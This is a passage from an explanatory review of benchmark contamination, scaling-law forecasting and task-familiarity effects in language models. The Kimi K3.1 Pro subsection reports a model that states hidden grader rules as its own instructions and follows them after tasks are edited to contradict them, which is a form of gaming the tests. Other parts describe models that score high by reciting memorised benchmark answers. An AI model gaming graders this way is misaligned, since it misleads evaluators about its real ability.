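Here x might be ordinary web text and y the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the same data could reach on x and y. K and κ are constants fitted to the results, and the curve is a straight line if κ is 1. Increasing the model's size only moves it along this curve, while changing the training data produces a new curve.

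The choice of training data can have a large effect on benchmark loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two Mamba models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a broader collection of web pages. Their average losses on five collections of ordinary text were almost equal, at 3.63 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 3.61 for the C4 model. On the correct answers to five benchmarks, the FineWeb-Edu model's average loss was 3.88 and the C4 model's was 4.75. Nearly all of that difference came from school and exam questions, and the C4 model did slightly better on two benchmarks of everyday common sense. A Llama model, which has a quite different design, averaged 4.04 on the same answers after training on FineWeb-Edu, much closer to the Mamba model trained on the same data.

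Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. They call this underlying idea the perplexity-capability correspondence and support it mainly with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results. Commercial developers rarely train on the same data, so a low loss on new text is much better evidence of ability when comparing sizes within one family than when comparing rival companies' models.

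Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in text from July 2026. Models that did better on scientific papers than their overall rate would suggest tended to do the same on code, with a correlation of 0.84. The same comparison between code and news gave a correlation of −0.02.

### Why better prediction need not mean more correct answers

A model can assign higher probabilities to correct answers without choosing them more often. For example, on a multiple-choice question, a small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but chooses the wrong one.

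In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in five model families. For each question in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science, they calculated the correlation between the computation spent on training and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and accuracy was even less closely correlated with computation. Forecasting accuracy also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. On the same benchmark, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their Mamba model's loss on the correct answers followed the formula well, although its accuracy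 never rose above guessing.

Scores on individual tasks are therefore hard to forecast from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found a close fit to a simple scaling law in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Larger models may still have done better in the other 61% of cases, because scores can also rise in sudden jumps or along some other curve.

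Across many models, better prediction goes with better scores. Tan and colleagues gave their 80 models the MMLU exam questions and compared accuracy with the compression rate on scientific papers and code. The rank correlation was −0.88 (a lower rate means better compression). But larger models tend to do better on both, and the correlation does not control for size. MMLU also dates from 2020, long before most of these models, so some may have trained on its questions or similar ones.

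In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for text whose loss would track task scores even when training data changes. A language model extracted the main concepts from benchmark questions, and a search program found web pages about them. A second language model discarded irrelevant pages, and the first rewrote the rest as new explanations and exercises. Loss on this material tracked average scores across models with different designs and training data. When the team switched a model to different data partway through training, the relation between ordinary loss and scores jumped, while the relation for the new material stayed nearly the same. The method needs the benchmark's questions, so it cannot work for a benchmark that does not exist yet.

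If a larger model predicts new text better, that is good evidence that it has learned more than the contents of old documents. It is weaker evidence that the model will do better on new tasks. Most of the tokens in an article may have little to do with any particular skill, while success at a task can depend on a few tokens, such as the final figure in a calculation. Continuing a legal judgment well also doesn't show that a base model can take a client's instructions and draft a contract.

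The effect of outdated training data also depends on what knowledge a task requires. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models to name the holders of public offices in 2019, and those whose training data ended earlier were less accurate. But when the models were given news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data up to the end of 2009. Loss on future news would have been a poor predictor of performance on the second task.

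### Newer models on older benchmarks

Researchers can also track benchmark scores over time instead of measuring how well models predict text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the public Open LLM Leaderboard, and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves. They wanted to know what score a developer can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute.

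For each benchmark they drew an upper boundary, set so that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation should score at or below it. The formula is

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

where C is the computation and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, L is how far it can rise, and a and b determine where and how steeply it does so. Zhang and colleagues did not allow b to be negative. The boundary can therefore be flat, but it can't fall as computation increases.

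Zhang and colleagues had a good reason not to use the highest score, because one outlier could distort a boundary based on record scores. One model derived from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 48% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the model scored so high.

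To see whether the boundaries lasted, they divided leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning), the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within two points of the intended 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, and less markedly on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, too many newer models scored above the boundary. Across all six benchmarks the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on computation.

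Mathematics changed most. In a separate model of size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. On an older version of the leaderboard, which used different benchmarks, more computation already brought little or no gain on anything except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks were too old or badly contaminated.

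This work tests future models on old benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how old models do on future benchmarks. Developers of the later models could have trained them on the benchmarks' questions or on similar material. If such training had become much more effective, the boundary would probably have risen, so its stability on four benchmarks is somewhat reassuring. The rise in mathematics could come from better training methods, familiarity with such material, or both. Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only within the range of computation that the earlier models had covered, so their results don't show that one can forecast the scores of models far larger than any yet built.

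One of their analyses comes closer to a future benchmark. AIME 2025 is a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which became public in February 2025. Models released before then could not have trained on the published problems, but later ones could. Zhang and colleagues used scores on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, to predict scores on AIME 2025:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

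The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A positive γ would mean that later models did better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predicted, as one would expect if they had trained on the AIME problems. With 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a result at least as large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

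Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of contamination, though they can't rule out a modest amount. Another weakness of the comparison is that all 90 models came out after MATH-500. If the later models were also more familiar with that benchmark, their MATH-500 scores would be too high, and inflated AIME scores would look normal. The equation also leaves out model size, so it can't show whether larger models relied on familiar problems more than smaller ones did.

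## Memorised test questions

Contamination can let a model reproduce answers to questions it can't solve, whereas training on the test task may also help it with new questions.

### Borderline cases

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) suggests settling borderline cases by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Reworded and translated test questions count as contamination because it would have. Developers often clean their training data by searching for long runs of words that match a benchmark, but this misses reworded questions. The paper cites an experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to the level of GPT-4.

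A model can also get the answers to a benchmark that has stayed private. A medical question may be based on a published case report that is in the training data. A forecasting question may concern an event that happened before training ended. An agent (a model that can use tools) may find the answer on the web during the test, even if the benchmark appeared after the agent was trained. Angulo and colleagues call all of these "contamination", along with practice on questions of the same pattern, but most measurements concern the test's own questions.

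### Two effects of size

Larger models memorise more, which should inflate their scores more. But they also solve more questions unaided, and memorising the answer to a question they can already solve doesn't raise their scores.

A simple formula combines the two effects. Let a be the share of questions that a model would solve unaided and m the share that it has memorised. If it always gets memorised questions right, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, then

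score = a + m × (1 − a)

Suppose a small model would solve 40% of a test's questions without memorisation and has memorised 20% of them. It scores 52%, which is 12 points too high. A large model that would solve 90% and has memorised 50% scores 95%, which is only 5 points too high. The large model has memorised more of the test, but the gap between its score and its real ability is smaller. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's training data was clean.

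### A private copy of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. They commissioned the new problems and kept them private, so GSM1k was a future benchmark for every model they tested.

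Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote new ones that took that many steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then removed 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

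Zhang and colleagues also checked that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard, which had been the main difficulty with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate check, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time. The GSM1k problems may therefore be slightly easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on them.

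The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. In the Phi and Mistral families, nearly every size and version did worse on the new problems. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues call evidence of Goodhart's law.

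The strongest models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time, scored about the same on both tests. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. The formula above also predicts small gaps for models that solve nearly every problem, even if they have memorised many of them.

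Even a model with a gap could solve problems it had not memorised. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

To look for signs of memorisation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were exceptions. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned it the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet had similar gaps. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with a reward model, had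 one of the largest gaps despite assigning the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version to release by its GSM8K score.

Another test from the same period, cited by Zhang and colleagues, suggested substantial contamination even among the strongest models. Srivastava and colleagues turned problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into templates and filled in new numbers for each test. Templates produce only close variants of old problems, however, while GSM1k's annotators could invent new situations.

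A private copy is also expensive and loses its value once it is public. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025. Programming contests provide a steadier supply of new questions. For *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 contest problems in which a program must request information as it runs, and they update the set twice a year. Researchers can then compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training ended, as long as the newer problems are equally hard.

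### Planting copies of a test in training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added the MATH test set to their models' training data themselves, so they knew exactly what each model had trained on. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, into ordinary training text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size (34, 62, 93, 153 or 344 million parameters).

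Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and one copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens long. A hundred copies therefore made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's.

With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, even though the copies were a much smaller share of their training data. This supports the idea that larger models need less exposure to memorise a test, at least among these very small models.

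When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero regardless of the model's size or how many copies it had seen, so the copies had taught the models no usable mathematics. But models this small solve almost no competition problems without contamination, so the experiment can't show how memorisation and real skill combine in a model that has both.

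Contamination affected loss much sooner than it affected scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the models' loss on the test solutions:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

where R is the number of copies and C is the computation spent on training. C₀, α and E correspond to a, b and c in the general scaling law, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A single copy was enough to bring almost every model's loss below 3.594. If the formula held for any amount of computation, even unlimited training on the clean text would therefore help less than one copy of the test. This extrapolates very far from small models, so the exact limit deserves little weight. It does show that a low loss on old test questions can be very misleading.

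The effect weakened when Schaeffer and colleagues continued training some models on new text, up to 16 times the original amount. Uncontaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse because the copies became a smaller share of their training data. Extra training made the 34-million-parameter model worse once the data included about 32 copies, and the 93-million-parameter model worse with a single copy. Larger models thus gained more from the copies at first but lost that advantage more easily.

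Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similarly mixed effect, lowering the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raising it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were apparently learning something general while forgetting the memorised solutions.

Memorised solutions were also fragile. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for solutions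 of 400 tokens. One unusual token can interrupt a memorised solution, and a model that can't do the mathematics has no other way to reach the answer.

### Base models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for such recitation in four published base models, from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. "Benchleaking" is their word for contamination with test examples. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model continues with more questions in the same format, and they checked whether those questions came from the same test set.

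A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing were ignored, but paraphrases did not count. For programming problems, the code had to match the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. Questions already in the input were also excluded.

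Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often recited test questions in their original order. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it wrote out the next four with their solutions, including the original misspelling "examble".

The table shows the share of leaked questions on four of the 20 benchmarks. OpenBookQA tests elementary science and GPQA-Main graduate-level science.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main |
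|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% |

An exact match of this length is much stronger evidence than a high probability or a score gap, except on WinoGrande. That test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, so a model given one can often predict the other. All four models produced 12% to 15% of the test, which Qin and colleagues do not treat as evidence of leakage. A rate of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean, because a model may have memorised a question without reproducing it under these conditions.

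Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, counting the answer to every leaked question as wrong but keeping the total number of questions the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
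| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The comparison shows that contamination can vary greatly between models released at about the same time, but it can't isolate the effect of size because the models come from different companies.

### Why zero credit understates ability

The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for leaked questions, as if a model could not have solved any of them on its own. This is probably far too harsh on ERNIE, whose GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only about 20% of the questions had not visibly leaked and could earn credit. ERNIE therefore solved roughly 86% of those, about the same as the DeepSeek and Tencent models' original scores on the whole test.

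The same calculation for GPQA-Main gives 76% on the leaked questions and 50% on the rest. The other three models originally scored between 47% and 51% on the whole benchmark. If ERNIE's real ability is about 50%, contamination added around 9 points to its original 59%, while the Anti-Hack score takes away 26. On MATH-500, where the probe found no leaks, ERNIE had the highest score of the four. These figures could still overstate its ability, since some of the remaining questions may also have been in its training data. But they suggest that ERNIE's last place comes largely from the penalty and may be a poor measure of its ability.

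Subtracting a fairer number of points would still not reveal which questions the model can solve, as Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They study methods that try to suppress memorised answers while a model is writing. For each question q, they define

Δ(q) = the treated model's chance of solving q − an uncontaminated model's chance of solving q

Researchers usually judge these methods by comparing average scores, so positive and negative errors can cancel out. Suppose the treated model's chance of answering correctly is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half. Δ then averages zero, even though the model's chance is wrong on every question. Hou and colleagues instead average the absolute values |Δ(q)|, which gives 20 points. By this standard, giving zero credit is correct only for questions that the uncontaminated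 model would never solve. On GSM8K, their uncontaminated Llama 2 model never solved nearly a quarter of the questions, so zero credit would be wrong for the rest.

Their measure requires an otherwise identical model without the contamination, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial release.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Contamination can also enter during post-training. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents realistic command-line tasks and grades the results with tests the agents can't see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules from these tests as if they were part of its instructions. Qin and colleagues report that Schaeffer and Räuker observed this in 23.3% of the model's attempts and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro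 kept following the old rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with one attempt per task, using an automatic judge to identify hidden rules. While working normally, K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1 of 63. When prompted to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6 of 66. In a task that involved harmonising a melody for four voices in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range of each voice, which the tests checked but the instructions did not mention.

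According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, with much more computation spent on post-training. The two models therefore have the same base, so size cannot explain the difference, and post-training probably does. The hidden tests, or text describing them, may have entered the training data. Or the model may have practised on the same tasks, with the tests as its grader, and learned by trial and error which answers passed. Neither comparison shows which happened, or how many tasks K3.1 Pro passed because of it. K3.1 Pro also lost 15.8 points on MaxxBench, which alters familiar coding tasks.

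Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The benchmark is older than its version number suggests. Its maintainers describe version 4.0 as an update that repairs tasks, adjusts time and memory limits, and removes tasks that had become too easy, so many of the tasks were probably available before K3.1 Pro was trained.

### When contamination changes the ranking

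Inflated scores do not necessarily put models in the wrong order. If every model has memorised the same share m of a test, the earlier formula becomes

score = m + (1 − m) × a

and the model with the greater ability a still comes first. The differences between models shrink, but their order stays the same. This could be a fair approximation for an old public benchmark that most developers collected from the same web pages.

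Angulo and colleagues expect contamination to disrupt rankings because its effect depends on a model's size. Larger models did memorise more of the planted copies, which supports the claim about size. But if the larger model is also more able, the extra memorisation exaggerates its lead or offsets the ceiling effect, and the order may survive. The ERNIE results show that rankings are in greater danger when one developer's model has memorised far more of a test than its competitors have.

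*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on benchmark questions outscored one trained on far more clean data on some benchmarks, but not on average. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, and the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

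The contaminated model beat the one trained on 1.2 million clean examples on two of the six benchmarks, including Minerva Math, where it scored 44.5% against 37.5%. On AIME 2025, it scored 40% despite training on three copies of the problems, while the model with far more clean examples scored 60%.

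## Practice on the kind of task being tested

A model can gain points on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions. It may have learned the usual methods from similar exercises in its training data. It may also have learned the answer format, such as a single letter for a question with four options, and what the grader rewards. Programs that mark mathematics tests often look for the final answer in a particular place, and a model that writes a correct answer elsewhere can score nothing.

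Developers provide some of this practice on purpose. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, technical reports began to mention it in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of pretraining data by their benchmark results. Choosing data this way can favour test-like material even if nobody sets out to include it.

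### Past papers

Suppose a student prepares for a chemistry exam by working through ten years of past papers. Few people would call this cheating, since the student hasn't seen the coming exam and is mostly practising chemistry. But some of the extra marks will come from knowing how the examiners phrase questions and how long to spend on each, which won't help in a laboratory. A classmate who understands chemistry equally well but has never seen a past paper will probably get a lower mark.

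Whether this is unfair depends on what the mark is for. The mark will mislead a university that wants to know who understands more chemistry, but an employer who needs someone to answer exactly this kind of question next week can rely on it, because the student who practised is better at that. Practice increases familiarity and can also increase ability, and a single mark doesn't show how much each contributed.

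One remedy, proposed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, is to give language models the same practice on the kind of task being tested before comparing them. They liken such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and doubt that anyone can reliably detect it.

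### Newer and older models after equal practice

They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. For each model they estimated the computation spent on pretraining as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. They then fitted

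score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is the computation and r the score from guessing. Scores stay at r until log C reaches c, and then rise at a rate set by α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, every model got the same practice, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 problems from two public collections for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead practically disappeared. When the analysis used a more flexible curve, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K result is therefore compatible with a real lead of up to about six points.

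The researchers also produced such a lead artificially. They gave practice to a copy of each sufficiently large older model, but not to the original. The copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. Giving both groups practice afterward removed the difference.

An experiment with answer formats makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU, even though both benchmarks were already public. The standard method for ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a lead about as large as on MMLU appeared. Scoring MMLU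 by continuations removed the lead there. Memorised answers should have helped under both methods, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice without knowing more.

### Newer benchmarks have the same problem

In June 2024 the company Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard, partly because of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the replacements, with the same practice material as before. The table gives the newer models' original lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst model, since the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

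| Benchmark | Lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.3% of the gap | not significant |
| GSM8K | 25.0% | not significant |
| GPQA | 14.5% | at most 0.2 points |
| MuSR | 12.1% | at most 0.2 points |
| BBH | 9.7% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | 2.4 points |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 10.0% | more than 1 point |

The leaderboard's maintainers had considered GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro free of contamination. Newer models still led on them, but on GPQA and MuSR the lead disappeared when older and newer models had equal practice. As with the Wikipedia forecasts, practice gave an advantage even on unseen material.

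The newer models kept part of their lead on MMLU-Pro and MATH Lvl 5. They may have been better in some other way, or the practice may have suited these tests less well. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers reduced the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

The experiment shows that a relatively small amount of extra training gives older models the same advantage as newer ones. That advantage may still be worth something, because a model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems may learn some mathematics, as a person would. The experiment also assumes that practice has diminishing returns, so a model that has already practised a great deal gains little from more. The newer models' small improvements fit this assumption.

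Differences in practice can also make one family of models look better than another. Before the added practice, the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and the Qwen 1.5 models did better than the Llama 2 models relative to the computation used to train them. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve of score against computation. Across the 56 models, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking.

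### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers have called an ability emergent if small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do much better. Performance on MMLU looked emergent because the older models scored above chance only once their training computation reached about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

After 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, near the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. This was about one-seventeenth of the earlier threshold. The smaller models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't express it by choosing a letter. Scores on GSM8K changed in a similar way.

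Other researchers had argued that emergence comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the options, but the sharp rise on MMLU remained. Asking for continuations instead of letters made progress smoother, so the answer format seems to matter more here than the scoring rule.

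### Do rankings agree after equal practice?

If practice distorts comparisons on one benchmark, it should also make different benchmarks disagree about which model is better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, before testing it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

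To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Across all pairs of benchmarks, τ averaged 0.52 without practice and 0.76 with it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better in 76% of cases before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Even the two mathematics benchmarks disagreed considerably before practice, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 after practice.

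Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and paper abstracts from 2025, which were newer than any of the models. For base models, the ranking by prediction before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the differences between these models largely existed before fine-tuning. For models that already had instruction training, the average τ was only 0.51.

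A ranking of models after equal practice should carry over to a future benchmark if the models also get equal practice on that benchmark. This applies to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. Most future benchmarks, however, will test models as they are, so the lower agreement of 0.52 is the better guide for those.

Even if all models are equally unpractised on a new kind of task, their scores may not show how they differ. Without practice, several models may score no better than guessing, although they would differ clearly after a few thousand practice examples, as the Pythia models did on MMLU.

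The choice of models and benchmarks may also have raised the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models so different in size are easier to rank than two close competitors. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with practice. They also left out one whose original ranking disagreed with nearly all the others, and they attributed the disagreement to an unusual prompt.

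### Practice without a practice set

Equal practice requires suitable exercises, and for harder reasoning tasks these may not exist. AIME has no official training set. The choice of exercises can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. An evaluator who picks one collection may therefore be measuring how well that collection suits each model.

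Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more probable if it earns a reward. In the first stage, the model repeatedly attempts one problem with a known answer and learns what a valid response looks like. In the second, it works on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It produces 32 responses to each question, and those that agree with the most common answer earn the reward. If 60% of the responses to a question are right, training pushes the model towards being right nearly every time, but if the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

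Both stages can be necessary. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. These responses earned the reward because they agreed with each other, but only 25% were correct.

Practising on the test questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. Changing the single worked problem changed scores by less than one point. The method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91.

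They then compared base models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the fine-tuned versions had an average lead of 27 points in published results. After the new practice the lead nearly vanished. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows how extreme the effect can be:

| MATH-500 score | Published | After practice |
|---|---|---|
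| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned version | 50.0% | 46.3% |

A model can't learn that much mathematics from one worked problem, so the base model's original score must have greatly understated what it could do. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The second stage also makes a model more reliable on problems it used to solve only sometimes, which most users would consider a real improvement. The fine-tuned versions may have gained their lead this way. The published scores also came from other teams' tests, whereas Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which could handicap models that reason at length. Even so, models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, so some post-training seems to add more than familiarity.

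The method doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs can look completely different and a majority vote means little.

### Does narrow practice harm broader ability?

So far, this section has described practice as raising one score without affecting others. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training data resembling benchmarks improves narrow scores but also limits what else a model learns, though their evidence does not fully support this claim.

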